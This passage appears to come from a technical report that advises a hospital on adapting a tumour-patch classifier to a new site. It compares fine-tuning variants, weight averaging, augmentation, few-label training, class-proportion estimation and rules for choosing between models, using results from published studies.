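Ordinary fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, as the results on satellite images and VisDA suggested. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why with a two-layer linear model that predicts $v^\top Bx$. Here $B$ is the feature extractor and $v$ is the classifier, often called the head. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to $B$ is

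$$2\sum_i (v^\top Bx_i-y_i)\,v\,x_i^\top.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x_i$, multiplying this gradient by $u$ gives zero, so fine-tuning never changes $Bu$. Fine-tuning does change the features in the directions the source data cover, and the head adjusts to those changes. Target images that differ from the source in other directions keep more of their old features, which don't suit the adjusted head.

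The size of each update depends on the error $v^\top Bx_i-y_i$, which is large at first because the head starts from random values. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) therefore trains the head alone until the errors are small, then fine-tunes the whole network. Over ten distribution shifts, including one built from FMoW, Kumar and colleagues measured an average target accuracy of 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and 66% with training only the head. LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points on the target and 1 point on the source. Ordinary fine-tuning can still do better than training only the head when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor.

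WiSE-FT averages the weights of two networks instead. If $\theta_0$ are CLIP's original weights and $\theta_1$ the weights after fine-tuning, the final network uses $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$. This takes no further training and no target images. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports the following target scores:

| Network | FMoW, worst region (%) | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
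| Zero-shot CLIP | 23.8 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 46.0 | 39.9 |
| Average of the two, $\alpha=0.5$ | 49.5 | 46.1 |

Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each dataset added only 0.2 or 0.3 points over $\alpha = 0.5$, so a user without target labels loses little by using 0.5. On FMoW, the 3.5-point gain is not far below the five or six points that DANN and CORAL added to a fine-tuned DINOv3, and those methods used target images.

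Other tests are less consistent. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups, which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks. It used CLIP and a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images with the MSN method. The table gives the change in target accuracy, in points, relative to the MSN network without any of these methods.

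| Method | Camelyon17, MSN | Camelyon17, CLIP | iWildCam, MSN | iWildCam, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | +7.5 | +11.3 | −0.2 | −6.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +12.7 | +14.2 | −5.9 | +4.8 |
| Model soups | +11.7 | +9.5 | −0.1 | −4.8 |

All three methods helped on Camelyon17, though the CLIP columns also include the effect of changing the network. These results use all 302,436 labelled source patches. With 15,000 patches, most of the methods no longer improved on the reference.

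WiSE-FT with CLIP was the exception, but Singh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for it on Camelyon17. In the formula above, this means no averaging, so the gain probably came from how they fine-tuned CLIP. This is plausible because zero-shot CLIP is close to chance on tissue and would add little to an average. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) similarly found no benefit from WiSE-FT on iWildCam and attributes this to CLIP's weak zero-shot performance there, although the other two studies found a gain. For the hospital's classifier, a better choice is the version that Singh and colleagues used with MSN, which averages the weights of the network when only its head has been trained with its weights after LP-FT.

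For image-text networks, *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) proposes FLYP, which turns each class label into a caption and continues CLIP's contrastive training on the labelled images. Across seven shifted datasets, two of them from WILDS, FLYP averaged 4.2 points above standard fine-tuning and just over one point above LP-FT. On iWildCam, it beat the best earlier leaderboard result by 2.7 points.

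The choice of optimizer can affect accuracy under distribution shift as much as feature alignment often does. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven networks on five shifted datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW. Average target accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the first layer, which usually has less than 1% of the weights, raised SGD's average to 76.7%. They chose the learning rate and stopping point using only source data.

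However, source data can be a poor guide to when to stop training. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* fine-tuned DINOv2 on three Camelyon17 hospitals and tested it on the fifth using log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The average log-loss was 2.09 when the epoch was chosen by source validation, 0.82 when it was chosen with pseudo-labels on target images, and 0.43 for the best epoch. A classifier that always answered "50% tumour" would score 0.69, so even the models chosen with pseudo-labels were badly overconfident. A few dozen labelled cases from the target hospital would help check the stopping point.

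### Augmentation for a known shift

If the hospital can see what has changed, the company may be able to imitate the change during training. Here, pathologists could compare the colours of the new slides with those in the training set, and the company could then vary the stain colours of the training images over a range that covers both.

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, even general colour augmentation helped ERM a great deal on Camelyon17, though augmentation did little for FMoW and iWildCam. Stain augmentation needs no target labels and very little tuning, so the hospital should ask for it before alignment. It may help less if the pathology network was already trained on many stains.

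### Training on target labels

The hospital could also train on some of its 200 labelled cases, which can work well. In Koh and colleagues' Camelyon17 tests, training on a single slide from the test hospital improved ERM about as much as augmentation later did.

Wang, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation*, measured how many labelled target images fine-tuning needs to match unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA). The models trained on computer-generated street scenes, from either the video game GTA5 or the SYNTHIA dataset, and then had to label every pixel of real ones. Wang et al. used the same labelled target images either to fine-tune the source model or to choose the settings of six UDA methods. The table compares fine-tuning with IAST, a self-training method and the best of the six. Scores are the average overlap between predicted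 and true regions, in percent.

| Labelled target images | GTA5, fine-tuning | GTA5, IAST | SYNTHIA, fine-tuning | SYNTHIA, IAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 46.7 | 50.4 |
| 50 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning on five labeled images matched or beat FADA, an adversarial alignment method that scored 45.2% when adapting from GTA5 and 39.2% from SYNTHIA. Fine-tuning overtook IAST somewhere between 10 and 50 images. Choosing settings for the UDA methods took fewer labels than training. ADVENT's score ranged from 6.9% to 43.7% depending on its settings, but five labeled images were enough to choose settings that gave every UDA method at least 97.9% of its best score from GTA5.

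In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), labels helped much less. Matching the paper's unsupervised method took about 1,000 labelled target images when fine-tuning a whole image classifier, and about 4,000 when fine-tuning only the last layer. The type of label probably explains much of the difference, since a fully labelled street scene has a label for every pixel, while an image classifier gets one label per image. For training, the hospital's pathologists might therefore do better to outline the tumours on a few dozen slides, which would label thousands of patches, than to label 100 single patches. Choosing the slides carefully may also save work. *Active Learning Based Domain Adaptation for Tissue Segmentation of Histopathological Images* (2023) used a model's early results to decide which samples pathologists should label when a bladder cancer model moved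 to another hospital.

Target labels and feature alignment don't always combine well. On VisDA, *Active Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) reports that adversarial training raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.5% without target labels. But as labelled target images were added, ten at a time, the adversarially trained model got worse while ordinary fine-tuning got better. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) argues for using a few labels to correct an adapted model only along the directions where source and target differ, and shows theoretically that this can help when there are few such directions.

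Musgrave and colleagues would train on any available target labels, but a hospital also has to know whether the classifier is safe to use. So it makes sense to keep 100 labeled cases for testing and use only the rest for training and tuning.

### Estimating class proportions

The share of patches that contain tumour affects how useful the classifier is, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it detects 95% of tumour patches and correctly labels 95% of normal ones. If half of all patches contain tumour, 95% of the patches it flags do too, but if only 5% contain tumour, half of the flagged patches are normal.

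The hospital can estimate this share by combining its few labels with the classifier's predictions on all the unlabelled cases. This is called prediction-powered inference, which Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, extend to models trained on another domain. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled cases, the basic estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

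Here $f$ is 1 when the classifier predicts a tumour, and $y$ is 1 when the case is a tumour. The first term is the share of unlabelled cases that the classifier flags, and the second corrects for the classifier's average error. Suppose it flags 30% of the unlabelled cases. Among 100 labelled cases, it raises 8 false alarms and misses 2 tumours, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate is 24%. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with more than 8 using the labelled cases alone.

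The labelled cases must be a random sample of the hospital's cases, so any extra ones from patients with known metastases don't belong in this calculation. Unlike the label-free estimates used to correct for class proportions, this estimate doesn't assume that tumours look the same in both hospitals. It can be less precise than one from the labels alone when errors are more common than tumours. Vadlamani and colleagues avoid this by weighting the predictions according to how well they match the labels, which makes their estimate at least as precise with large samples.

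The company can use the estimate to adjust the classifier's probabilities and to judge whether alignment is likely to force errors, as it would if the training patches were half tumour and the hospital's were 95% normal. Some published results avoid this problem by using a class-balanced target set, which the hospital can't build without first knowing the labels. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023), for example, tested alignment on Camelyon17's 600,000 mostly normal unlabelled patches, but also on 85,000 class-balanced target patches with their labels hidden.

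### Trying alignment with a fallback

If a well-trained baseline still falls short and the class proportions are similar, alignment may be worth trying. The company should train a source-only model and a few alignment models with the same backbone, augmentation and fine-tuning. It then needs a rule for choosing among them, and should decide in advance to keep the source-only model unless alignment clearly beats it. Without such a rule, alignment would usually do harm, since only a quarter of the DANN checkpoints in Ericsson and colleagues' study beat source-only training.

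Letting a validator choose between the adapted and unadapted models is not a reliable fallback. Ericsson and colleagues tried this on Office-Home with methods that adapt a model without its source data. The candidates always included the unadapted model, which had an accuracy of 56.5%. For one method, choosing the model with the most confident predictions still selected models with an average accuracy of 4.8%. These were not feature alignment methods, but confidence can mislead in the same way with DANN.

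Labelled slides from a hospital outside the training set are a better basis for choosing one alignment model. However, in the first WILDS study, results on such slides favoured CORAL on Camelyon17, and it then failed at the test hospital. The deploying hospital should therefore compare the chosen model with the source-only model on its own 100 test cases, and only once. If it compared 20 models on those cases, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best would score about 87% by luck. Related models make many of the same errors, so the boost from luck would be smaller in practice, but it would still favour whichever method was tried most often.

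If the two models disagree on 12 of 100 cases, alignment would have to beat the source-only model by about seven points to be clearly better. Most of its gains on modern backbones are smaller than that, so the hospital would usually keep the source-only model. A new pathology backbone might also fall short of that margin, but results from 20 hospital pairs already support using one.

### Later shifts and crafted inputs

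DANN and CORAL match the source to one set of target images. If the hospital later replaces its scanner, the new slides come from a different distribution, and Ben-David and colleagues' bound for the old distribution no longer applies. Alignment across several known hospitals doesn't guarantee success at the next one either. CORAL used this approach on Camelyon17 and failed at the test hospital.

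Alignment also gives no guarantee against images that someone has altered to cause errors. The bound limits average error over the target distribution, while an attacker looks for individual inputs on which the classifier fails. Features from two hospitals can match perfectly even if a tiny change to one slide would make the classifier give a different diagnosis. The hospital would need to test for such attacks separately.

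To detect later shifts, the hospital needs to keep labelling random cases after deployment. If it labels 100 new cases every few months and accuracy is near 80%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two checks is about 11 points. A smaller decline would become clear only after several checks, so the hospital should also watch for warning signs that need no labels, such as a sudden change in the share of patches the classifier flags.
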